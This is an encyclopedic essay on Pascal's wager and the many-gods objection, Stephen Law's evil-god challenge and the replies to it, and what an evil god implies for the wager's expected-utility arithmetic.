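# Stephen Law's evil-god challenge and the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

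## Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection before 2010

Pascal's wager is a practical argument for believing in God, rather than a proof that God exists, from the *Pensées*, the unfinished notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Pascal argued that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should believe anyway, because the believer stands to gain an infinitely happy afterlife and risks only finite losses. The many-gods objection, among the oldest replies, is that Pascal ignored other possible gods, whose rewards would favour other choices. In 2010 the British philosopher Stephen Law, writing about the problem of evil rather than wagers, argued that belief in an all-powerful, all-evil god is about as reasonable as belief in an all-powerful, all-good one. His argument bears on the objection because the dispute over many gods depends on how probable one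 possible god is compared with its opposite.

### The wager's table

Pascal's reasoning is an early example of decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a coin game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads. A player ends up $2 ahead or $1 behind, so with a fair coin the expected utility of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Not playing has an expected utility of 0. On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which here is playing.

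Pascal works up to his main argument in stages. He first treats God's existence as an even bet, and remarks that a player forced to bet at those odds should certainly stake one life to win three. An eternity of happiness is a far larger prize, and once the prize is infinite the even odds stop mattering. The argument that philosophers usually call the wager drops them. It uses this table, in which f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite values:

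| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Here f1 and f3 are the values of a religious and an irreligious life, respectively, in a world without God, and f2 is whatever the non-believer gets if God exists. Some readers of Pascal replace f2 with infinite punishment, but the argument does not require this. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, interprets wagering for God as a lifelong course of action, a set of practices that foster belief, rather than a decision to believe on the spot.

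Calculating with ∞ takes a few special rules. Adding a finite number r to infinity gives infinity (∞ + r = ∞), as does multiplying infinity by a positive number r, however small (∞ × r = ∞). By the usual convention, ∞ × 0 = 0. The expression ∞ − ∞ is undefined because ∞ + 1 and ∞ + 2 both equal ∞, so subtracting ∞ from each would make ∞ − ∞ equal to both 1 and 2.

With these rules the two expected utilities are:

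- Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞
- Wager against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3 = a finite number

The first line has the same value whether p is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, while the second can never exceed the larger of f2 and f3. On these premises, anyone who gives God a positive probability should therefore wager for God. A strict atheist who sets p at exactly 0 avoids this conclusion, because the first line then equals f1 and nothing in the argument makes f1 larger than f3. But many philosophers hold that only a contradiction deserves a probability of zero, and on that view this reply is open only to people who think the idea of God is contradictory.

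### The imam, the skeptic and Cargile's gods

Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, dismissed the wager by writing, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." He saw a problem in the right-hand column of the table. Because Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, "God does not exist" covers every world without that God, including worlds with a different one. If a god who rewards Muslims infinitely has a positive probability, then Islam has infinite expected utility by the same arithmetic as Christianity.

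In 1982 the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and of Odin, among others, to the list of rivals. Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that a rival god undermines the wager only if it offers an infinite reward, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin, and if its conditions for salvation conflict with those of Pascal's God. If some common core of belief would satisfy all the gods, a wagerer could adopt just that core.

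Diderot's remark also leaves the atheist with a worse bet than the theist. If every god considered rewards some kind of theist, Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, while non-belief has only finite value. Jeff Jordan, one of the wager's most prolific defenders, accepted this "ecumenical" result, in which the wager gives a reason to choose some religion but doesn't determine which. A non-theist might reply by adding an inclusive god who saves everybody, which gives non-belief infinite expected value as well. Duncan (2018) thinks this reply is too weak in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, because the inclusive god saves theists too. A theist therefore has that chance of salvation plus a second chance, from a god who favours his or her own religion.

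The non-theist needs a skeptic-favouring god, a possible god who saves non-believers and not believers. Duncan, following Jordan, credits the first use of this god against Pascal to the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen in 1898. David Hume had come close in his *Dialogues*, though without mentioning the wager. He suggested that if a divine being took offence at human follies, only the philosophical sceptics, who try to suspend judgment on such lofty subjects, would have a claim on its indulgence. In the twentieth century Mackie and the American philosopher Michael Martin both used the idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, by the philosopher Paul Saka, describes their version as the "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying humbly skeptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who take up theism out of self-interest. Pascal appeals to self-interest,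 so this god would punish Pascal's converts in particular. Martin also imagined a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Such figures are opposite-payoff gods, possible gods whose rewards and punishments reverse those of the god on whom one wagers.

Cargile (1966), in *Pascal's Wager*, showed that inventing gods is easy. For any real number x, we could imagine a god who prefers contemplating x to every other activity, which gives more gods than an infinite list could hold. Later writers added gods who save only people who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines, or who require us to step on every third crack in the sidewalk.

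The number of gods creates a separate difficulty for Pascal. Nobody can give infinitely many gods the same ordinary positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. To treat them alike, someone might give each an infinitesimal probability, one smaller than every ordinary positive number. But infinity multiplied by an infinitesimal need not be infinite, so the wager could no longer rely on an infinite expected value for Pascal's God or any other. This objection blocks the wager by reducing p, the probability given to each god, whereas the better-known form leaves those probabilities unchanged.

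### Three gods and three infinities

Duncan states that form with just three gods. One saves only Christians, one saves only Muslims and one saves only non-theists, and each annihilates everybody else. The finite values, f1 to f9, are numbered afresh:

| | Christian-favouring god (pC) | Muslim-favouring god (pM) | Skeptic-favouring god (pS) | No god (pN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f1 | f2 | f3 |
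| Choose Islam | f4 | ∞ | f5 | f6 |
| Choose non-theism | f7 | f8 | ∞ | f9 |

If all four probabilities are positive, the expected utilities are:

- Christianity: pC × ∞ + pM × f1 + pS × f2 + pN × f3 = ∞
- Islam: pC × f4 + pM × ∞ + pS × f5 + pN × f6 = ∞
- Non-theism: pC × f7 + pM × f8 + pS × ∞ + pN × f9 = ∞

Each row contains one infinite payoff, which is enough to make its expected value infinite. The non-theist only has to give a skeptic-favouring god a probability above zero, not believe in one, and Pascal asked no more than that of the atheist. The expected values are still infinite if pS is a billionth of pC.

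Pascal's wager faces a worse problem if worshipping the wrong god leads to hell rather than annihilation. In Saka's encyclopedia article, a worshipper of Yahweh receives an infinite reward if Yahweh exists and an infinite punishment if Allah does, and the worshipper of Allah faces the reverse. Each then has some chance of ∞ and some chance of −∞, and the sum is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The choices therefore have no expected utilities to compare, whereas they tie if the punishment is annihilation.

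### Breaking the tie

Defenders of the wager answered that two bets with infinite expected utility need not be equally good. In this debate, a tie-breaker is a reason to prefer one god to another when wagering on either has infinite expected utility. George Schlesinger proposed a general tie-breaker in 1994, writing that when the expectations are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its ...".

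Duncan gives an example that strongly supports the rule. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if the marble drawn is black, and the other wins if it is white. For a prize of a million dollars, anybody would take the first ticket. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same infinite expected utility, yet it would be absurd to think them equally good.

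Pascal needs a rule like Schlesinger's even if his God has no rivals. Hájek imagines tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of that plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinite, just like the expected utility of wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if your lottery ticket wins, or of going out for a beer, since a beer-drinker has some small chance of ending up a believer. Schlesinger's rule ranks these options correctly, because wagering outright gives a better chance of salvation than wagering on a coin toss. Hájek grants that the rule seems plausible but points out that Pascal never appeals to it. Roy Sorensen called it ad hoc, meaning roughly that it lacks the theoretical foundations of expected utility. Paul Bartha has since tried to supply foundations with a theory that compares infinite utilities by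 their ratios.

Even if Schlesinger's rule is well founded, it removes the wager's attraction, which was that the exact probability of God did not matter. Under the rule, the choice depends entirely on the probabilities. If pC is 0.00002 and pS is 0.00001, Christianity beats non-theism, and if the two figures are swapped, non-theism wins. A defender of the wager now has to say which gods are more likely, even though the argument began from Pascal's premise that "reason can decide nothing here".

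Jordan replied that invented gods do not "enjoy the backing of a living tradition". Because generations of inquirers have not vetted them, he argued, they are "maximally implausible", and a wagerer may leave them out of the table just as someone betting on a coin ignores the possibility that it will land on its edge. Removing the Professor's God and Cargile's gods gives non-theism a finite value again and restores the ecumenical wager.

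Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacked this restriction on epistemological and anthropological grounds. In his encyclopedia article, he doubts that anyone can distinguish a filter against "bizarre" or untraditional gods from prejudice. Citing Sorensen, he adds that it seems irrational to ignore an option one admits is possible when the stakes are high enough. The coin is therefore a poor model. A gambler can ignore the chance of it landing on its edge because little depends on that outcome, but would stop ignoring it if that outcome won an infinite prize.

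Saka also argues that restricting the wager to real religions would not rescue theism. He describes a kind of atheistic Buddhism in which people attain nirvana by clearing their minds, including of thoughts about God. If nirvana is infinitely good, non-theism also has an infinite payoff, and no one has to invent a god to get it. James Franklin has defended the wager as an argument for Paris in 1660, where he takes Catholicism and atheism to have been the only serious options. Saka replies that the educated French of that time knew of Islam from the Crusades and of Protestantism from their own wars of religion.

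Jordan could include the untraditional gods in the table and claim only that they are less probable than the traditional ones, which is all that Schlesinger's rule requires. The Buddhist example would still count against him, because it also has a tradition behind it. Pasternack (2012), who defends the wager himself, doubts in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that vetting by past generations is worth much as evidence. Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Newton, but he did not know what Newton knew, and the belief that demons cause disease was traditional for centuries.

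In 1989, William Lycan and Schlesinger had offered a different reply, based on simplicity. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argued that the simplest conception of God is that of an "absolutely perfect" being, because perfection implies all the other attributes traditionally ascribed to God. A god with a favourite number requires a longer description, which makes him less probable. Unlike Jordan's filter, this tie-breaker does not depend on what anybody happens to have believed. It works well against Cargile's gods but is much less decisive against a skeptic-favouring god, since the description "absolutely perfect" leaves open whom such a being would save, and a perfect being might well prefer honest doubt to calculated belief.

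Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argued that simplicity cannot settle the choice among equally probable gods. On his account, Lycan and Schlesinger treat this choice as if it were a problem for empirical science, and the methods of science do not solve it. He did not abandon the wager, and proposed a solution he considered closer to Pascal's own intuitions. Saka counts him, with Jordan, among those who hold that the wager at least favours theism in general. But a god who favours skeptics would save no theists of any kind, so that position requires showing that such a god is less probable than the gods who reward belief.

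Appeals to tradition and simplicity are most effective against gods with arbitrary tastes. An opposite-payoff god is harder to rule out because his description may be no longer than the original, with one policy reversed. Gods who save everybody help neither side, since under Schlesinger's rule they add the same chance of salvation to every choice. The wager's defender has to show that the god he bets on is more probable than that god's opposite, without the kind of evidence that would have made a wager unnecessary. Duncan prefers to replace the infinite reward with an enormous finite one, but he faces the same comparison of probabilities.

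## Law's evil-god challenge and the replies to it

In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks theists to explain why the good-god hypothesis is significantly more reasonable than the evil-god hypothesis. The good-god hypothesis is that an all-powerful, all-knowing and maximally good creator exists. The evil-god hypothesis differs only in that the creator is maximally evil.

The idea of defending an evil god with the theist's own arguments was about forty years old when Law published his challenge. Edward Madden and Peter Hare discussed it in *Evil and the Concept of God* (1968), followed by Steven Cahn (1976), Peter Millican (1989), Edward Stein (1990) and Christopher New (1993). Collins (2018), in a defence of Law also titled *The evil-god challenge*, notes that many of them seem unaware of each other's work. Law came across Millican's article only after a journal had accepted his own.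 Madden and Hare held that defences of a good god and of an evil god have the same structure, and Cahn, Stein and New agreed. Law thinks this claims too much, because some defences of a good god have no equally good counterpart and some arguments suit an evil god better. He suggests only that the two cases roughly balance.

### The argument

The usual evidence against a good god is the amount of suffering in the world. A good god would allow suffering only for a good enough reason, but much of it seems to have none, so a good god probably does not exist. Law makes a parallel argument, which he calls the problem of good, against an evil god. An evil god would allow love, pleasure and beauty only if they served some greater evil, but much of the good in the world seems to serve none, so an evil god probably does not exist. Law thinks most people find this argument decisive and dismiss the evil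 god as absurd as soon as they hear of him.

Theists answer the problem of evil with theodicies, explanations of why a good god allows evil. For each of the popular ones Law offers a reverse theodicy, which explains why an evil god allows good:

| | Why a good god allows evil | Why an evil god allows good |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Only free people can be virtuous, though some will choose evil | Only free people can be wicked, though some will choose good |
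| Character | Suffering helps people to grow morally and spiritually | Happiness gives people something to lose, and losing it makes them bitter |
| Second-order values | Some goods require evils, as charity requires need | Some evils require goods, as jealousy requires someone worth envying |
| Afterlife | Eternal bliss will outweigh earthly suffering | Eternal suffering will outweigh earthly joy |

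On free will, for instance, Law points out that an evil god could have filled the world with puppets that always behaved unpleasantly. But puppets are not responsible for what they do, and an evil god would want people to choose cruelty for themselves. Some theists say that God's reasons lie beyond human understanding, but a believer in an evil god can say the same about that god's reasons.

According to Law, reverse theodicies usually amuse people, including theists. If they do little to defend belief in an evil god, it is hard to see why theodicies with the same structure should do much to defend belief in a good one.

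Law pictures a set of weighing scales for each hypothesis, with the reasons for belief on the left and a pointer that shows how reasonable the belief is. His symmetry thesis is the suggestion that the two pointers end up in roughly the same place. Many popular arguments for God's existence belong on the left of both scales, because a first cause or a designer need not be good. Even the ontological argument, which infers that the greatest conceivable being exists because existing is greater than not existing, can be adapted to an evil god, since the worst conceivable being would be worse if it were real.

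In *The Gap in the Evil God Challenge*, Hendricks and Mooney argue that theists have long faced the difficulty Law raises, as the "gap problem". An argument for a first cause or a designer does not show that this being is the God of traditional theism. An evil god is one of many candidates, so whatever closes the gap in favour of a good god also answers Law. They are right, but the reverse theodicies still make it harder to exclude the evil god just by pointing to the good in the world.

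The symmetry thesis can support two conclusions. The weaker is that theists have not justified believing in a good god rather than an evil one. The stronger is that belief in a good god is unreasonable, which requires the further premise that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. Neither conclusion is a reason to believe in an evil god, since both hypotheses may be false. Law challenges theists to show where the symmetry fails, without asserting that the symmetry thesis is true. Lancaster-Thomas (2021), in a thesis on the challenge, also puts the burden of proof on the monotheist.

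### A god who lies

Law argues that miracles and religious experiences need not favour a good god, though many people take them as signs of one. An evil god might well hide his character, and would have no trouble convincing people that he was good. He might also appear to two peoples, give each instructions that contradict the other's, and back both sets with miracles. Each side would then think it had divine authority, which Law calls "a recipe for ceaseless conflict, violence and suffering". It is harder to see why a good god would do this, so the conflict among the world's revelations is, if anything, better evidence for an evil god.

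Gel (2025), in *Who Knows!*, replies to Law with Descartes's old worry that a deceiving god might lie to us about everything. His "Anti-Skepticism Principle" is that, all else being equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that leads less towards radical scepticism. He imagines a man called Smith, whom an evil god allows to enjoy what seems to be a normal family life. The god then reveals that it was an illusion, tortures him, wipes his memory and starts again. Gel argues that an evil god would enjoy this and, with unlimited power, could do it without giving up any other evil. If such a god exists, we have reason to suspect that our own lives are like Smith's. A good god would want people to love one another and discover things, and for that they need fairly reliable minds.

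Collins had partly anticipated this. He wrote that deception is only one kind of evil and that people need a fairly accurate picture of the world to harm each other effectively; a brain in a vat, for example, can't hurt anyone. Gel answers that an evil god could let people perceive the world accurately while they are doing harm but deceive them about everything they love.

How much this favours the good god depends on what counts as evidence. If we take it as known that our minds are reliable, that fact is more likely under a good god and so is evidence for one. If we don't, Gel allows that his argument may be more practical, giving us a reason to prefer the good-god hypothesis without showing that it is more likely to be true.

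### Where the two cases differ

Law grants two differences in the theist's favour. One is that Christians have traditionally traced suffering to the Fall, the sin of Adam and Eve, an explanation with no obvious counterpart for an evil god. Law gives it little weight because he takes it to require a real Adam and Eve. Hendricks (2018) calls that assumption dubious in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*. He cites Alvin Plantinga's version, in which human sin is a "happy fault" because God's response to it, the incarnation and atonement, makes the world better.

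The other difference concerns free will. If freedom is good in itself, an evil god has to allow something good in order to get freely chosen evil, whereas a good god does not have to allow a matching evil to get freely chosen good. Law accepts this but thinks it gives the good-god hypothesis only a small advantage. He suggests that points supporting the evil-god hypothesis, such as its explanation of miracles, may cancel that advantage.

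Collins resists even that concession. Freedom can be an instrument of cruelty, as in *Sophie's Choice*, where an Auschwitz doctor makes a mother choose which of her children will die and so gives her a share of the guilt. Collins also thinks that some theodicies work better in reverse. Theists sometimes say that God lets people suffer to test their faith. An evil god who wanted irrational worshippers would have to put some good into the world, since without it belief in him would be rational. A strict division between heaven and hell would also suit an evil god. Collins borrows an argument from the philosopher Theodore Sider to show that any such division will almost certainly send one person to bliss and another of nearly equal merit to torment.

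In *Meeting the evil god challenge* (2020), Page and Baker-Hytch doubt that an evil god would have any use for free will. In their "torture world", nobody is free, and everyone suffers constant pain while watching family members suffer it too. In "mixed world", which resembles ours, things often go badly, but people are free and can sometimes improve them. Page and Baker-Hytch conclude that an evil god would create torture world, because everyone they asked would rather live in mixed world. The opposite extreme is "bliss world", where people are passively and permanently happy. Many of us would hesitate to exchange our lives for that, which suggests that a good god might have reason to create mixed world instead. If so, the mixture of good and evil we observe is stronger evidence against an evil god than against a good one.

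This objection is hard to answer, partly because it needs no theory of what evil is. Collins suggests two answers. The first is that every terrible world may have a worse one, so no god could create the worst. But that doesn't explain why an evil god stopped so far short of torture world. The second is that the worst hatred may be hatred of the good, which an evil god can indulge only by creating creatures who are at least somewhat good. This explains more, but it does so by choosing an aim for the evil god that fits our world. Collins admits that nobody has given a principled account of what such a god would want, but he replies that theodicies have the same fault, since God wants virtue in one and faith, welfare or justice in another.

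Page and Baker-Hytch doubt that an evil god would create anything, because a being full of hatred might also hate himself and prefer to wallow alone. Rad Miksa reached a similar conclusion in 2022, arguing that an evil god would be too possessive to share anything. Both accounts are speculative, and it is at least as easy to imagine a cruel god who wants victims.

Other critics have appealed to simplicity, as in *Why God is probably good* (2019), or to the practical benefits of believing in a good god, as Anastasia Scrutton does. Symes (2024) replied at book length in *Defeating the Evil-God Challenge*. In The Panpsycast's *Episode 131, 'In Defence of God's Goodness' with Jack Symes*, he granted that the challenge has merits but held that there are enough asymmetries to defeat it. Law and Lancaster-Thomas endorsed Symes's book.

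### Whether an evil god is possible

Charles Daniels argued in 1997 that an evil god could not exist. He held that people always aim at what they judge to be good, and do evil only because they misjudge. An all-knowing being never misjudges, so it would never do evil. Law replies that this argument confuses two senses of "good". An evil god judges cruelty "good" in the minimal sense that he wants to achieve it, but he can still know that it is morally evil. In *The Evil God Challenge* (2015), Keith Ward argues that an all-knowing being would share every pain it created, and so would not freely create any. But the self-hating god that Page and Baker-Hytch imagine might not mind sharing that pain.

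Classical theists, in the tradition of Augustine and Aquinas, hold that evil is only a lack of good, as blindness is a lack of sight. On this "privation" theory, a wholly evil being makes no sense, because it would consist of nothing.

Law has an answer to every argument that an evil god is impossible. Even if the argument is right, we can set it aside and ask how reasonable it would otherwise be to believe in an evil god. If the good in the world would make that belief highly unreasonable, theists still have to explain why the evil in the world doesn't make belief in a good god highly unreasonable too.

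Page and Baker-Hytch call this the "bracketing move" and think it fails. The move relies on the intuition that the world contains too much good for an evil god to have made it. But many theists also find it obvious that the world contains far more good than evil, and if they are right, the problem of good is harder than the problem of evil. Law gives this second intuition little weight because it is subjective, but the first seems equally subjective. Page and Baker-Hytch also question whether theists reject the evil god for the reason Law supposes. In their informal survey of about 60 theist philosophers, only three gave the amount of goodness as their primary reason. The survey is too small to prove much, but their charge that Law is inconsistent doesn't depend on it.

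If the bracketing move fails, even an inconclusive argument against the possibility of an evil god makes him less probable. Let n be the probability that at least one theory that rules him out is true. The probability that he exists is then at most 1 − n. Page and Baker-Hytch think n is quite high, because several theories of morality rule him out. For instance, if God's will or character sets the standard of goodness, then God counts as good whatever he is like. An evil god fits most easily with the "Platonist" view that moral truths are independent of God.

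Suppose, for illustration, that n is 0.6, that these theories leave the good god's probability unchanged, and that the two gods would otherwise be equally probable. The evil god is then 0.4 times as probable as the good one. That would break an exact tie, but Law suggests only a rough balance. If both probabilities are tiny, a ratio of five to two may not make the good god "significantly more reasonable".

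Similar theories lie behind moral arguments for a good god, which hold that objective right and wrong could not exist without him. Law emphasises that arguments for God's goodness are controversial even among theists. Gel replies that everything in philosophy is controversial. His reply is fair, since a controversial argument may be sound, but the theist's case against the evil god is still only as strong as the moral argument behind it.

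Collins tries to parody the impossibility arguments rather than use the bracketing move. Augustine argued that when a wound heals, it doesn't move somewhere else, so it was only ever an absence of health. Collins thinks this argument is poor and easy to reverse. When a healthy person falls ill, their health doesn't move somewhere else either, so health might just as well be an absence of illness.

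Page and Baker-Hytch object that Law criticized a weak argument for the privation theory of evil. They prefer an argument from how we use the word "good". A good car and a good cake share no particular quality, but each meets the standards for things of its kind, and a bad one falls short of them. Badness is therefore a thing's failure to be as it should be, and they see no way to reverse this. *The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge* (Collins 2024, in print 2026) examines whether the best arguments for the theory have equally plausible parodies.

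Collins considers the arguments of Peter Forrest (2012) and Christopher Weaver (2015) the strongest objections to the symmetry thesis. Forrest argues that an all-knowing being is more likely to act from good motives than from evil ones. Weaver argues that an evil god is impossible, because a maximally evil being would have to be evil necessarily, so moral reasons could never motivate it. But an all-knowing being would know its obligations and therefore have a reason to fulfil them. If a reason must be able to motivate whoever has it, no being could be both maximally evil and all-knowing. Collins replies that a god who could have done good and refuses is worse than one who had no choice, so a maximally evil god need not be evil necessarily. He admits that his replies only partly answer the two objections, but he thinks theism's remaining advantage is modest and that modest advantages on the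 other side offset it.

### Sceptical theism

Hendricks accepts the symmetry thesis for the sake of argument and attacks the premise that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. He takes Law to infer that, because we can't think of a reason why an evil god would allow a particular good, there probably isn't one. Sceptical theists reject the matching inference about a good god allowing evil, arguing that we cannot tell whether the reasons we know of are representative of all the reasons there are.

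Hendricks compares the search for a reason to looking for a rabbit in a garden. Not finding one is good evidence that there isn't one if the garden is small and we can see all of it, but shows very little if the garden is vast and partly closed off and our eyesight is poor. He concludes that the problem of good fails, and so does Law's ground for calling belief in either god unreasonable.

Law argued in 2015 that sceptical theism opens a "Pandora's box". If we can't tell what reasons God may have, we can't tell whether he has a reason to deceive us. Someone who sees an orange on a table then couldn't reasonably believe that it is there. Hendricks replies with the example of an essay by the philosopher William Alston, who revealed near the end that he had chosen its title to deceive his readers. We now know that authors may have reasons to choose misleading titles, and we can't tell in advance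 which authors do, but we may still reasonably expect a book called *Dogs* to be about dogs.

The comparison is not quite fair to Law, because readers have checked many titles against the books and found them nearly always accurate, whereas a sceptical theist has no independent record of how often God deceives people. Hendricks also argues that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from faculties that are working properly, whether or not the believer can rule out deception. This is a respectable theory of knowledge, but the argument works only for people who accept it.

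Even if Hendricks's reply succeeds, it protects the evil god as well as the good one. A theist who adopts it gives up the most familiar reason for thinking an evil god improbable and needs another. Hendricks suggests several, including the evidence for Jesus's resurrection and the long-established religious practice of Christians, which has no evil-god equivalent. In *The proper basicality of belief in God and the evil-god challenge*, Hendricks (2022) argues that belief in an evil god is unjustified even if he exists, while belief in God is probably justified if God exists. But an unjustified belief can still be true, so this argument does not by itself show that the evil god is less probable than the good one.

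## What an evil god adds to the many-gods objection

Law does not discuss Pascal's wager, but his evil god resembles some of the gods that Pascal's critics invented. Oppy (2004) points to this likeness in a footnote to *God, God\*, and God’* by referring readers to the "Perverse God" in writings on the wager. The likeness is only partial, because Law's god wants the greatest possible suffering and so torments everybody after death, while an opposite-payoff god treats worst the people whom the good god would save.

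### Two kinds of evil god

Suppose Law's evil god exists with probability pE and each of his victims suffers a loss of L. Adding him to the wager's table subtracts pE × L from the expected utility of every choice. If L is finite, the comparison between belief and non-belief does not change. If L is infinite, the expected utility of wagering for God becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. This is more a defect in the arithmetic than a reason against belief, since no choice changes what this god does.

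A god who torments believers and annihilates everyone else can cancel the wager. If the good god gives believers a reward of H and the evil god gives them a loss of H, each with probability p, they contribute p × H − p × H = 0 to the expected utility of belief. They also contribute nothing to the expected utility of non-belief. The evil god only has to treat non-believers better than believers by as much as the good god treats them worse, so he doesn't have to reward them.

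Nothing in the evil-god hypothesis implies that its god punishes believers and spares non-believers, and mercy towards non-believers would be out of character for a maximally evil being. He might still hurt believers more, because betraying their trust would add to their torment, or he might save his worst cruelty for honest doubters. These are guesses about his motives, but the wager depends on them. On an exact version of the symmetry thesis, the good god and the evil god are equally probable. If nine-tenths of the evil god's probability belongs to a god who treats everyone alike, only the remaining tenth can count against belief. The good god's probability must also be divided, because he may save everyone. To cancel the wager, an evil god who singles out believers would have to be as probable as a good god who saves only believers, and Law does not compare those two probabilities in his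 argument.

### How close the probabilities must be

Duncan avoids a tie between his two lottery tickets by giving salvation an enormous finite value, H. The ticket for a black marble is then worth 0.999999 × H and the ticket for the white one 0.000001 × H, so the first is worth 999,999 times as much as the second.

Hájek objected to finite values because God could always have made heaven a little better, which seems unworthy of a perfect being. Rival sects could also compete for converts by promising ever greater rewards. Duncan replies that the finite value H models the idea that salvation is incomparably good, but does not measure how good it is, so anyone who finds that worldly pleasures still matter beside H should choose a larger number.

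With H in place of ∞ in the table of three gods, the difference between the two expected utilities is:

EU(Christianity) − EU(non-theism) = H × (pC − pS) − c

Here pC and pS are again the probabilities of the Christian-favouring and skeptic-favouring gods. The figure c combines the finite payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and represents what a Christian loses in worldly terms. Belief therefore has the higher expected payoff if pC − pS is greater than c/H. H is so large that c/H is almost zero, so Duncan concludes that, for practical purposes, belief is the better bet whenever pC is greater than pS.

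The same formula applies to an evil god who singles out believers, with his probability in place of pS. Take an invented case in which H is one trillion, c is 100 and the god who saves believers has a probability of 0.000001:

| Probability of the opposite-payoff god | Lead of belief over non-belief |
|---|---|
| 0.0000004 | 599,900 |
| 0.00000099 | 9,900 |
| 0.0000009999 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | −100 |
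| 0.00000101 | −10,100 |

In the second row, the two gods' probabilities differ by 1 percent, or 0.00000001. Multiplying that difference by a trillion gives 10,000, and subtracting the worldly loss leaves belief ahead by 9,900. The worldly loss changes the result only if the probabilities are within one part in ten thousand of each other, and a larger H would require them to be even closer.

Rough symmetry is therefore not enough to cancel the wager. In the first row the evil god is 0.4 times as probable as the good one, as in the earlier illustration. Law might accept that ratio as a rough balance, but at that ratio a bettor has an overwhelming reason to believe. His small concession about free will also matters more here, because in his own argument other points only have to offset it approximately.

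### Someone who leans one way

Duncan accepts that the wager depends on this comparison but argues that nobody can make it. He grants that the New Testament is some evidence for a god who saves only Christians, but considers it weak because its authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. He counters this evidence with the moral argument that a perfect being would not deny people salvation because of morally innocent beliefs.

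The philosopher Philip Quinn defended such a god by arguing that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so nobody who misses out has a complaint. Duncan answers with a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to every pupil except one with red hair. None of the pupils deserved sweets, but the teacher still acted wrongly. He concludes that any perfect god who saves only some people on the basis of their beliefs has a probability of "a small fraction of 1% at most".

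The argument also counts against the sceptic-favouring god, but less heavily. The wager starts from the premise that there isn't enough evidence to believe in God, and a god who saves people for withholding belief on those grounds at least rewards an intellectual virtue. Scripture therefore favours the god who rewards believers, and morality favours the god who rewards sceptics, but Duncan thinks their probabilities are so close that no human being can tell which is higher. If so, the sceptic may decline the wager and the believer cannot rely on it.

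Jackson, however, suspects in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity* that many Western atheists and agnostics think every religion very improbable but would admit that, if one were true, it would be Christianity. She thinks these people should wager without waiting for further evidence.

The problem remains even if someone greatly doubts their own judgment. Suppose they think it 51 percent likely that the evidence, properly weighed, favours the Christian god by 0.00000001, and 49 percent likely that it favours the skeptic's god by the same amount. The average gap is 0.0000000002, which multiplied by a trillion gives 200, twice what the believer gives up.

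Duncan's best reply is that nobody's probabilities are this precise. Oppy represents a person's confidence by a range of numbers instead of a single one. If the ranges for the two gods overlap, some numbers favour belief and others favour non-belief, so expected utility doesn't settle the choice. This reply works for a person who has no view about which god is likelier. But Duncan has to tell someone who leans slightly towards one god that the leaning goes beyond the evidence. He may be right, but his argument shows only that scripture and morality support opposite conclusions, and that it is hard to measure how strongly each does so. It doesn't show that a person who finds one of them slightly stronger has made a mistake.

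### Scripture, simplicity and morality

The tie-breakers offered by the wager's defenders look different if the god who reverses the payoffs is evil. Law did not apply his argument to these tie-breakers, so what follows is an inference from it.

Scripture is evidence for one god over another only if it is more probable under the first. The New Testament counts against an honest god who favoured sceptics, because he would be unlikely to inspire it. A deceiving god who planned to betray Christians would have a reason to inspire a false scripture, since it would lead people to become Christians. Jordan thought a long religious tradition lent a god some support, but a successful deception would also produce such a tradition.

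This weakens the appeal to scripture but does not defeat it. A deceiver could have sent any of countless false messages, so he was less likely than the Christian god to send the one Christians received. The difference is smaller for Law's deceiver, who sends many messages at once by giving conflicting revelations to several peoples. Gel's argument that we should disfavour gods who lead us towards radical scepticism also matters more here than it did against Law. If the two gods would otherwise be equally probable, and this argument makes the deceiver even 1 percent less probable than the good god, belief comes out ahead by 9,900 in the example.

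Law replies to the appeal to simplicity by imagining two hypotheses about the English town of Swindon. The first is that elves live there, and the second adds that each elf has a fairy sitting on its head. The first is simpler but not significantly more reasonable, because the evidence against both is overwhelming. This is a good answer to someone who thinks simplicity can make belief in God reasonable, but it does not help a critic of the wager. If an eternity of happiness depended on betting on one of the two hypotheses, the sensible bet would be on the elves without fairies.

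Lataster, in *The Problem of Alternative Monotheisms*, doubts that simplicity is a guide to truth at all. The philosopher Richard Swinburne had argued that infinite power is a simpler hypothesis than some large finite amount, and noted that scientists once preferred an infinite speed for gravity and for light. Lataster observes that the scientists were wrong in both cases. This is a fair point against Swinburne's examples, but a bettor who thinks simplicity is probably some guide to truth still has a reason to favor the simpler god. That reason is limited, because the good god and his opposite seem about equally simple.

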